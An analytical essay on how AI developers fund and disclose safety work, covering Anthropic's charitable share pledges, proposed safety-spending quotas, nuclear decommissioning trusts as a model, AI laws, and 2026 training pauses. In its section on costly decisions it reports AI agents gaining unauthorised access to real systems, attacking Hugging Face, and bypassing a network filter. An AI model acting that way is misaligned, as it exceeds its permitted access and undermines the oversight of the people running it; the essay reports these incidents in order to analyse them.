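The fund holds 846.8 million shares, which were worth about $74 billion on 23 November, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Anthropic has not said when it will start spending them. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic still controls the money. Charity regulators probably cannot supervise it as closely as they supervise the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's governance and a report on its progress towards its mission, according to The Straits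 Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. Until then, the only firm limit on the fund's giving is that it may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or politics.

The fund also cannot vote to press Anthropic to spend more on safety, because its shares carry no votes, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Anthropic's staff have also made pledges, and about half take part in the company's donation programme. The company gives three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each share pledged by newer staff. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring in roughly $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. Many staff give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts run by a charity. Donors permanently give up the shares and then recommend which causes should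 receive the money.

This arrangement does best on the test of an independent holder, because neither Anthropic nor the employee can take the shares back once the charity has them. It does worse on the other tests, because the law sets no deadline for a donor-advised fund to pay money out and donors may choose almost any charity. Nobody can require donors to fund independent AI safety research, though some probably will, perhaps on an unprecedented scale.

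The seven founders' pledges of 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, are the least secure. Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give or to whom.

The Straits Times reports that about a fifth of Anthropic's shares are meant for public purposes, counting the fund, the staff programme and the founders' pledges. None of this appears to be reserved for safety work inside Anthropic, and the same is true of the company's smaller gifts. It has promised $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places people early in their careers at nonprofits. In 2026 it also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that money pays for political work, not research.

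### When charity depends on the share price

Nearly all of this charitable money is held as shares in the companies themselves. Within days of Anthropic's listing, a fall in the share price had reduced the combined value of its fund, staff pledges and matches from about $156 billion to $144 billion. A safety budget held in shares would shrink in a bad quarter, and would shrink most after a serious accident, when the company would most need the money.

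Charity can also give people an unselfish reason to want a higher share price. Suppose delaying a model would lower Anthropic's price by 5%. At the listing price, the founders' shares would lose about $7 billion. If they keep their pledges, charities would bear $5.6 billion of that loss and the founders only $1.4 billion. A founder who cared only about her own wealth would mind the delay much less than if she had made no pledge. A founder who cared about her favourite charities as much as her own wealth would mind it just as much as without the pledge, and might feel better about opposing it.

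The Public Benefit Fund adds a threshold to this incentive. TechCrunch reported that the baseline for extra shares is the $83 listing price, so the board could add more once the price reached $124.50. At that price, 2% of the company would be worth about $42 billion. A board that wanted to make this gift might hesitate to accept a delay that would keep the price at $120. But the board could decline to make the gift at $125, or perhaps find another way to give at $120. This discretion weakens both the promise and the pressure from the threshold.

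Charities that hold the shares for many years at least have the same reason for caution as any long-term investor. A harder problem arises if Anthropic's staff become the main donors to the groups that evaluate Anthropic, because an evaluator that published an alarming result could reduce its own future income. The evaluator could protect itself by asking donors to sell their Anthropic shares before giving, or by collecting several years' funding in advance.

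### Spending a fixed share on safety

A rule that applied to every developer would not depend on any one company's willingness to fund safety. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues (2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, a share they argued would be comparable to spending on making AI more capable. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. The money would fund work such as making AI systems honest, understanding how they work inside, and testing them for dangerous abilities.

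A common share is easy to state and, unlike OpenAI's fixed amount, grows with the company. If all developers comply, it also stops a careless one from gaining an advantage by spending less on safety than its rivals. But it might not slow anyone down. In Gan's model, a compulsory safety share did much less good than a common limit on making systems more capable.

The main objection is that companies would relabel work they already do as safety. Suppose a developer spends $12 billion on research, including $0.6 billion on alignment research and dangerous-capability testing, $1 billion on security and $2 billion on making its products reliable. Its safety share is 5% if only the first item counts, but 30% if all three do. The developer could then reach a third by adding $0.4 billion, which it might also spend on reliability. It could avoid even that by moving some model training from the research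 budget to product development, which would make the total smaller.

A Chinese tax policy provides good evidence that companies relabel other spending to meet a quota. China taxed companies at 15% instead of 25% if, among other conditions, their research spending exceeded a set percentage of sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that companies increased their reported research, partly by relabelling administrative expenses, and estimated that relabelling accounted for about 24% of reported research spending. The policy still produced some real research, so relabelling makes a quota less effective but not useless.

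Other work may be easier to relabel as safety research than as ordinary research, because experts disagree about what counts as safety research. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, found that scores on many common safety benchmarks rise along with a model's general abilities. A developer could therefore improve its safety scores by building a more capable model. A narrower definition would help, such as counting only work that an outside panel thinks the company would not have done for profit. The panel would need to see unpublished research and would sometimes be wrong.

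The one-third share is also a round number that nobody has derived from the size of the risk. In the earlier model, the best safety budget depends on the danger and the cost of reducing it, not on the size of the research budget. A developer that doubled its research on a harmless product would not need to double its safety spending, while one close to building a very dangerous system might need to spend much more than a third. There may also be too few qualified people to spend that much well at first. These problems justify adjusting the share over time, but they do little to justify letting the companies set it, since they have so far published little that would help anyone work out a better number.

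### Nuclear decommissioning funds

American law already ring-fences money for one kind of safety work, the cleanup of closed nuclear reactors. Removing the radioactive parts and cleaning the site can take decades. By then the reactor earns nothing, and its owner may be bankrupt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore requires owners to show during the reactor's life that the money will be available.

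Most owners use a trust fund. Where state regulators set electricity prices, customers usually pay into it through their bills. An independent power company that buys a reactor normally receives the existing fund with it and must cover any later shortfall itself. The NRC sets the minimum amount by a formula that depends on the reactor's type and size, and on the current cost of labour, energy and waste disposal.

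An outside trustee, usually a bank, holds the money beyond the owner's control. The owner may withdraw it only for decommissioning, unless the NRC grants an exemption. The owner must report on the fund at least every two years, and every year once the reactor is close to shutting down. If the fund falls short, the owner must add money or provide a guarantee, and the NRC can take enforcement action against an owner that does neither. The trustee may not invest directly in the owner's shares, so that the fund keeps its value if the company fails. The charitable funds at OpenAI and Anthropic would not meet this rule.

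Shortfalls still happen, often because a reactor closes early. Suppose decommissioning will cost $1 billion in today's money and the fund earns 2% a year above inflation. An owner who pays in for 40 years needs to contribute $16.6 million a year. If the reactor closes after 20 years, the fund will hold only about $400 million. The owner can add the missing $600 million or wait for the fund to grow, which would take another 46 years. The NRC allows up to 60 years for decommissioning.

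Vermont Yankee had a similar problem when it closed in December 2014. Its fund held about $665 million, but its owner, Entergy, estimated that decommissioning would cost $1.24 billion. Entergy planned to wait decades for the fund to grow before dismantling the plant. In 2019, it instead sold the plant to NorthStar, a demolition company that promised to finish most of the work by 2030.

Entergy also wanted to spend some of the fund on storing used fuel, which the NRC's formula does not cover. The NRC allowed this despite objections from Vermont, which also complained about plans to use the fund for costs such as property taxes. So even this fund faced disputes over what counted as decommissioning. But unlike OpenAI under its promise, Entergy had to ask for permission, and an opponent could see and contest the request.

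A similar fund for AI might require each developer to pay an outside trustee a fee for every unit of computing power it uses in training. The trustee could pay for testing and long-term research, including research inside the company. The fund might have to reserve chips as well as money, because OpenAI's leaders would not give the Superalignment team the chips it needed. A trustee with its own cloud contract could supply chips without asking the developer's leaders.

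Nuclear decommissioning is easier to fund than alignment research, however, because engineers can estimate its cost and inspectors can tell when it is finished. Nobody knows how much alignment research is enough, so the regulator would have to choose an amount with much less information. A ring fence could protect that amount from managers, but the regulator would still not know whether it was the right one.

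### What AI laws require

Current AI laws regulate developers' safety procedures but let them decide how much to spend on safety. The California law that protects employees who report serious dangers also requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, which can help outsiders check whether developers follow their safety procedures.

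The European Union comes closest to addressing safety resources. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to meeting the EU's legal requirements. Companies that sign it promise to give the people who manage severe risks appropriate staff, money and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. But the code does not set amounts for what is "appropriate", so a regulator would find it easier to act against a company with no safety team than against one that had halved its team.

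Required procedures can still protect some spending. If a law made developers test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and a proper test cost $10 million, managers could not cut that budget to zero without breaking the law. Procedures are also harder to relabel than spending, because an auditor can ask to see the test. This protection works best for tests before a release. It works less well for long-term research, because a developer can end a project that might have produced a result in five years without skipping a step that an auditor could point to.

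California's law could let developers bind themselves to a safety budget. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own published plan. If a company wrote into its plan that it would give a tenth of its computing power to alignment research each year, breaking that promise could be illegal. The company could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A million dollars is little money to these companies, so having to explain the change publicly would probably deter them more than the fine.

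## What AI developers disclose and what they did when safety was costly

California makes large developers explain changes to their safety plans, but it doesn't make them publish what they spend on safety. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic left this figure out of the September draft of its prospectus, so readers couldn't tell whether the safety budget was growing or shrinking as the listing approached. The company told investors that safety work was "resource-intensive", that it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff, and that the returns on safety were unclear.

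### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic reported on 17 September that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic called the figures conservative because when computing power helped safety and capability equally, it counted that power as capability work.

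That choice could greatly change safety's reported share. If 10% of research computing served both purposes, for example, the share would be 6% by Anthropic's method, 11% if the company split the shared work evenly, and 16% if it counted all the shared work as safety. Anthropic also acknowledges that some safety research depends more on people than on chips (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

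Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter. If half of that went to research and the July week was typical, the 6% used for safety research came to very roughly $300 million of computing power in the quarter, not counting salaries. By the earlier illustration, delaying growth like October's by one month would cost more than twice as much, and the 6% does not include the cost of delays.

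Journalists have reported the 12% in conflicting ways. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research computing used by AI-driven research, not by safety work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", which leaves out the restriction to research and narrows safety to one activity. Business Today and the Israeli newspaper Globes agree with The Indian Express, so EconoTimes is probably mistaken.

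The figures will be more useful once there are several. Anthropic says it will publish them regularly and promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators working within the company will monitor them. The July week fell after Anthropic began the listing process and before its shares were on sale, so it could serve as a baseline for judging what the listing changed.

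### Figures for other developers

OpenAI has not accounted for the computing power it promised to safety in 2023. In September 2026 it said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI systems, and it released six. Outsiders can learn about failures from such reports, which may matter more than knowing budgets, but they can't learn what OpenAI spent on preventing those failures.

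Alphabet and Meta each reported spending more than $40 billion on research and development in 2024. These totals cover everything from search to virtual reality headsets, and neither company lists AI safety separately. Zuckerberg told the US Senate in January 2024 that Meta had spent over $20 billion on safety and security since 2016 and had around 40,000 people working on it. Most of that effort went into policing social networks such as Facebook and Instagram, so the figures don't show how much Meta spends on testing its AI models.

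Headcounts have the same problem. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. He knew the staff, and the departures were real, but a count that included the engineers who block misuse of ChatGPT would have been much larger. Headcounts are also less informative now that AI does so much of the work. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, nearly six for every employee.

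The estimate by Bengio and colleagues that 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety does not show what share of budgets goes to safety either. Using it that way would assume that a safety paper costs as much to produce as any other paper, and that companies publish the same fraction of both kinds of work. A claim that a developer spends some percentage "on safety" is of little use unless it comes with a total, a date and a definition.

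### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, grades developers on their safety practices. For its July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Existential safety was the weakest category across the industry.

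The reviewers relied largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, plus a survey that five of the nine companies completed. A company can therefore raise its grade by publishing more, and might halve an unpublished safety budget without lowering its grade. All three companies that failed had ignored the survey. Mistral objects that the method penalises developers who release their models' weights, because business customers then add the safety controls they need. The reviewers include well-known critics of the industry, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, so another panel might have graded more generously.

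The grades do not follow ownership closely. Google DeepMind has no independent trust or nonprofit above it but scored the same as OpenAI. Zuckerberg and Musk each control their companies, but Meta moved up while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Nine companies are too few to rule out an effect of ownership, but a large, simple effect would probably be visible.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The four have very different owners but face the same rivals, and investors have little power over Zuckerberg or Alphabet's founders. This suggests that competition, or a change of opinion that spread through the industry, explains the shared retreat better than shareholders' demands do.

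### Six costly decisions in 2026

| Decision | Date | Stated reason | Known cost or saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | 24 February | Stopping alone would not help if rivals continued | Avoids the cost of a future pause |
| Anthropic pauses some training environments and moves about 150 engineers | August | Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests | Several weeks of some training |
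| OpenAI pauses some training | August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks of one kind of training, and a longer wait for its largest planned run |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Disclosed by 15 September | Safety and security | No figure given |
| OpenAI pauses further work on its most capable models | September | An agent got round limits on its internet access | No figure given |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported on 28 September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | A planned October release |

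Anthropic originally promised to stop building its models if their abilities outstripped its ability to control them, according to a summary by Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a public plan for handling dangerous abilities in its models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

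Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training models while its competitors pressed ahead. His argument is about competition, but it is also a judgement about what would make the world safer, and he may sincerely believe it. The policy's earlier rules required the board to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so a manager could not have made this cut quietly.

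Investors could have asked for the change, since Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round earlier that month. They had been buying its shares at rising prices for more than two years while the promise stood, but they may not have minded the promise because it cost nothing as long as the models were far from the thresholds. If so, they would have had a reason to object only in 2026, when keeping the promise was about to become expensive.

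Anthropic's August decisions, by contrast, favoured safety. On 30 July, the company had disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents, after an outside company misconfigured a test environment. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two flaws in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations, paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

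Those engineers were just under 3% of Anthropic's staff. Thezvi gives revenue of over $6.6 million a year per employee, or about $1 billion a year for 150 people. The real cost was surely much lower, because that average reflects the whole company's work, and more reliable products also bring in sales. Customers pay for security, reliability and privacy, so the move is good evidence that Anthropic takes failures in these areas seriously, but weak evidence that it would pay to prevent a rare catastrophe.

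OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for models it was preparing to release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). If the pause delayed a model that went on to add $10 billion to annualised revenue, it cost OpenAI about $0.4 billion in sales, which is only about 3% of the company's operating loss in a single quarter. Anthropic was also holding back some training that month, so each company was at less of a disadvantage to the other than if it had paused alone.

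The September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and much of the use of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI may have been responding to both.

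That same month, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The lack of an October release may have contributed to OpenAI's flat sales that autumn, along with customers' disappointment in GPT-6.2. But the decision also served OpenAI's commercial interests, because a business would not want to buy an AI agent that ignores the limits its user sets.

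Zuckerberg revealed Meta's delay of Muse AI while arguing that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay supported his argument because he was presenting Meta as able to police itself. His voting control meant that shareholders could not have forced or stopped the delay. Meta can also rely on advertising revenue during a delay, so a late model hurts it less than it would hurt OpenAI.

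### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

Anthropic has warned investors that its safety measures could cost them money by making its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that take fewer precautions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. If it released nothing for six months, it would have to rely on models of an age that now brings in less than a fifth of its revenue.

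Anthropic also told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was inherent to staying at the frontier. Wang and Soni point out that it released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published his September essay calling for a slower pace. But according to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, Amodei had proposed that the industry slow down together, without sacrificing companies' commercial advantage or America's lead. The release was consistent with that proposal, and with thezvi's conclusion that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

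Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, when it wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. It had confidentially filed for its listing on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026) and was telling investors to expect its first profitable quarter (R&D World, 2026). The company evidently did not think that talk of a pause would ruin the listing, perhaps because supporting such an option did not commit it to anything.

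Parts of Anthropic's prospectus give investors commercial reasons to support safety. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning that the company might discover a dangerous ability only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports another warning, that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. An investor who took both warnings seriously would want more testing before each release.

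The company also argues that it needs more powerful models to make AI safer, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. This may be true, since a better model can find more flaws in other models. But managers can use this argument, like the claim that revenue serves OpenAI's mission, to call almost any release a contribution to safety.

Anthropic's caution faced a more specific test in the autumn, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on how much AI was speeding up research at the company. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

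Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access but redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. It could have done so to protect trade secrets, to avoid alarming investors, or both. The report might have pleased some investors, because thezvi describes using AI to speed up AI research as the core of the company's business plan. If Cotra is right, what Anthropic does about the threshold will be better evidence about its new policy than the policy's wording.

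### How investors reacted

Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell by more than a third before the listing. In early October, prospective buyers thought a valuation of up to $2 trillion was fair, according to The Paypers. They cut this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on 5 November.

Amodei's essay and the first reports of the prospectus's long warnings about existential risk both came out in September, before these cuts. If buyers had seen the essay and warnings as a serious threat to returns, the estimate should have fallen earlier. Yeni Şafak's account makes this less certain, because it dates the $2 trillion valuation to mid-August and gives only slowing growth and price competition as reasons for the decline. Quarterly growth had dropped from 145% to 45%. Thezvi attributes the weak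 quarter mainly to customers' dislike of several Claude models, not to the August pauses.

Trevor Noren, an investment analyst at Sage Road Research, told the Los Angeles Times that "model misbehavior" matters to investors because it affects whether AI companies can grow. That is a reason to spend more on preventing it. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicts the opposite pressure, with analysts calling Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI releases a better model first. This is plausible but untested, because Anthropic has not yet reported quarterly results as a listed company.

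By the end of the year, funds that track stock market indexes could buy up to 30% of the Anthropic shares offered, according to an estimate in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). These funds buy whatever an index contains, regardless of a company's safety policies. The newspaper also reports that investors had grown more sceptical of AI companies because of the companies' huge spending and debts.

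Anthropic's shares have since fallen below their listing price. A fall over several weeks reflects news about the whole market as well as the company, so researchers cannot infer from it what shareholders think of safety spending. They could learn more from a listed developer's share price in the hour after it announced an unexpected delay to a new model. Even then, the price might drop because shareholders disliked the caution or because they had just learned that the model was dangerous.

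### Telling the explanations apart

OpenAI and Anthropic filed for listings in June and paused valuable training in August. On 29 September, a day after news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. These pauses suggest that courting investors does not always make a developer less careful.

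But the pauses fit several explanations. Investors may have wanted them, because another break-in could bring lawsuits and ruin a listing. Managers may have acted on their own judgement and accepted that investors would be unhappy. Or they may have decided that a short, visible pause would do less harm than another incident while they had shares to sell, in which case their caution could fade once they had raised the money. Fear of regulators could also have contributed, since California was investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

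Competition is a poor explanation for the August and September pauses, because it would have pushed both companies to keep training. It better explains why the pauses were short and why Anthropic gave up its promise of a longer one. Investors can also intensify competition. Wang and Soni write that some analysts told reporters no leading developer would slow down when valuations can change with each release. If so, a manager who worries about a rival's next model is also worrying about the next funding round, and asking which worry caused a cut makes little sense.

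Internal records could still separate the explanations in many cases.

| Record | Suggests investors if | Suggests competition if | Suggests managers' own judgement if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly safety budgets | Cuts come just before funding rounds or quarterly results | Cuts follow rivals' launches | Cuts follow new research findings |
| Board papers and minutes | Directors discussed how investors would react | Directors compared their release dates with rivals' | Directors debated whether the work was useful |
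| Letters and contracts with investors | An investor asked for lower spending or an earlier release | Investors left the timing to managers | Investors objected and managers went ahead |
| Planned and actual release dates | Dates move towards a share sale | Dates move when a rival announces a model | Dates move after safety tests |

Budgets would need to show the amount that goes to safety as well as its share of the total. Suppose safety's share of Anthropic's research computing fell from 6% to 4% in the year after its listing, while the total tripled. Safety researchers would have twice as much computing power, even though their share had fallen by a third. If Google DeepMind's share fell from 6% to 5% over the same year, competition or some other common cause could account for one percentage point of Anthropic's fall. The other point would be left for something particular to Anthropic,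 such as its new shareholders.

Board minutes may record only the business reasons for a decision, and if managers cut a budget because they expect investors to want it, there will be no letter from an investor. Emails and messages written at the time are often franker, but outsiders usually see them only when someone sues, as Musk did. The evaluators that Anthropic has promised to embed could keep a better record without a lawsuit. They could write down each model's planned release date and testing budget before anyone knows the test results, then record every later change and who asked for it.
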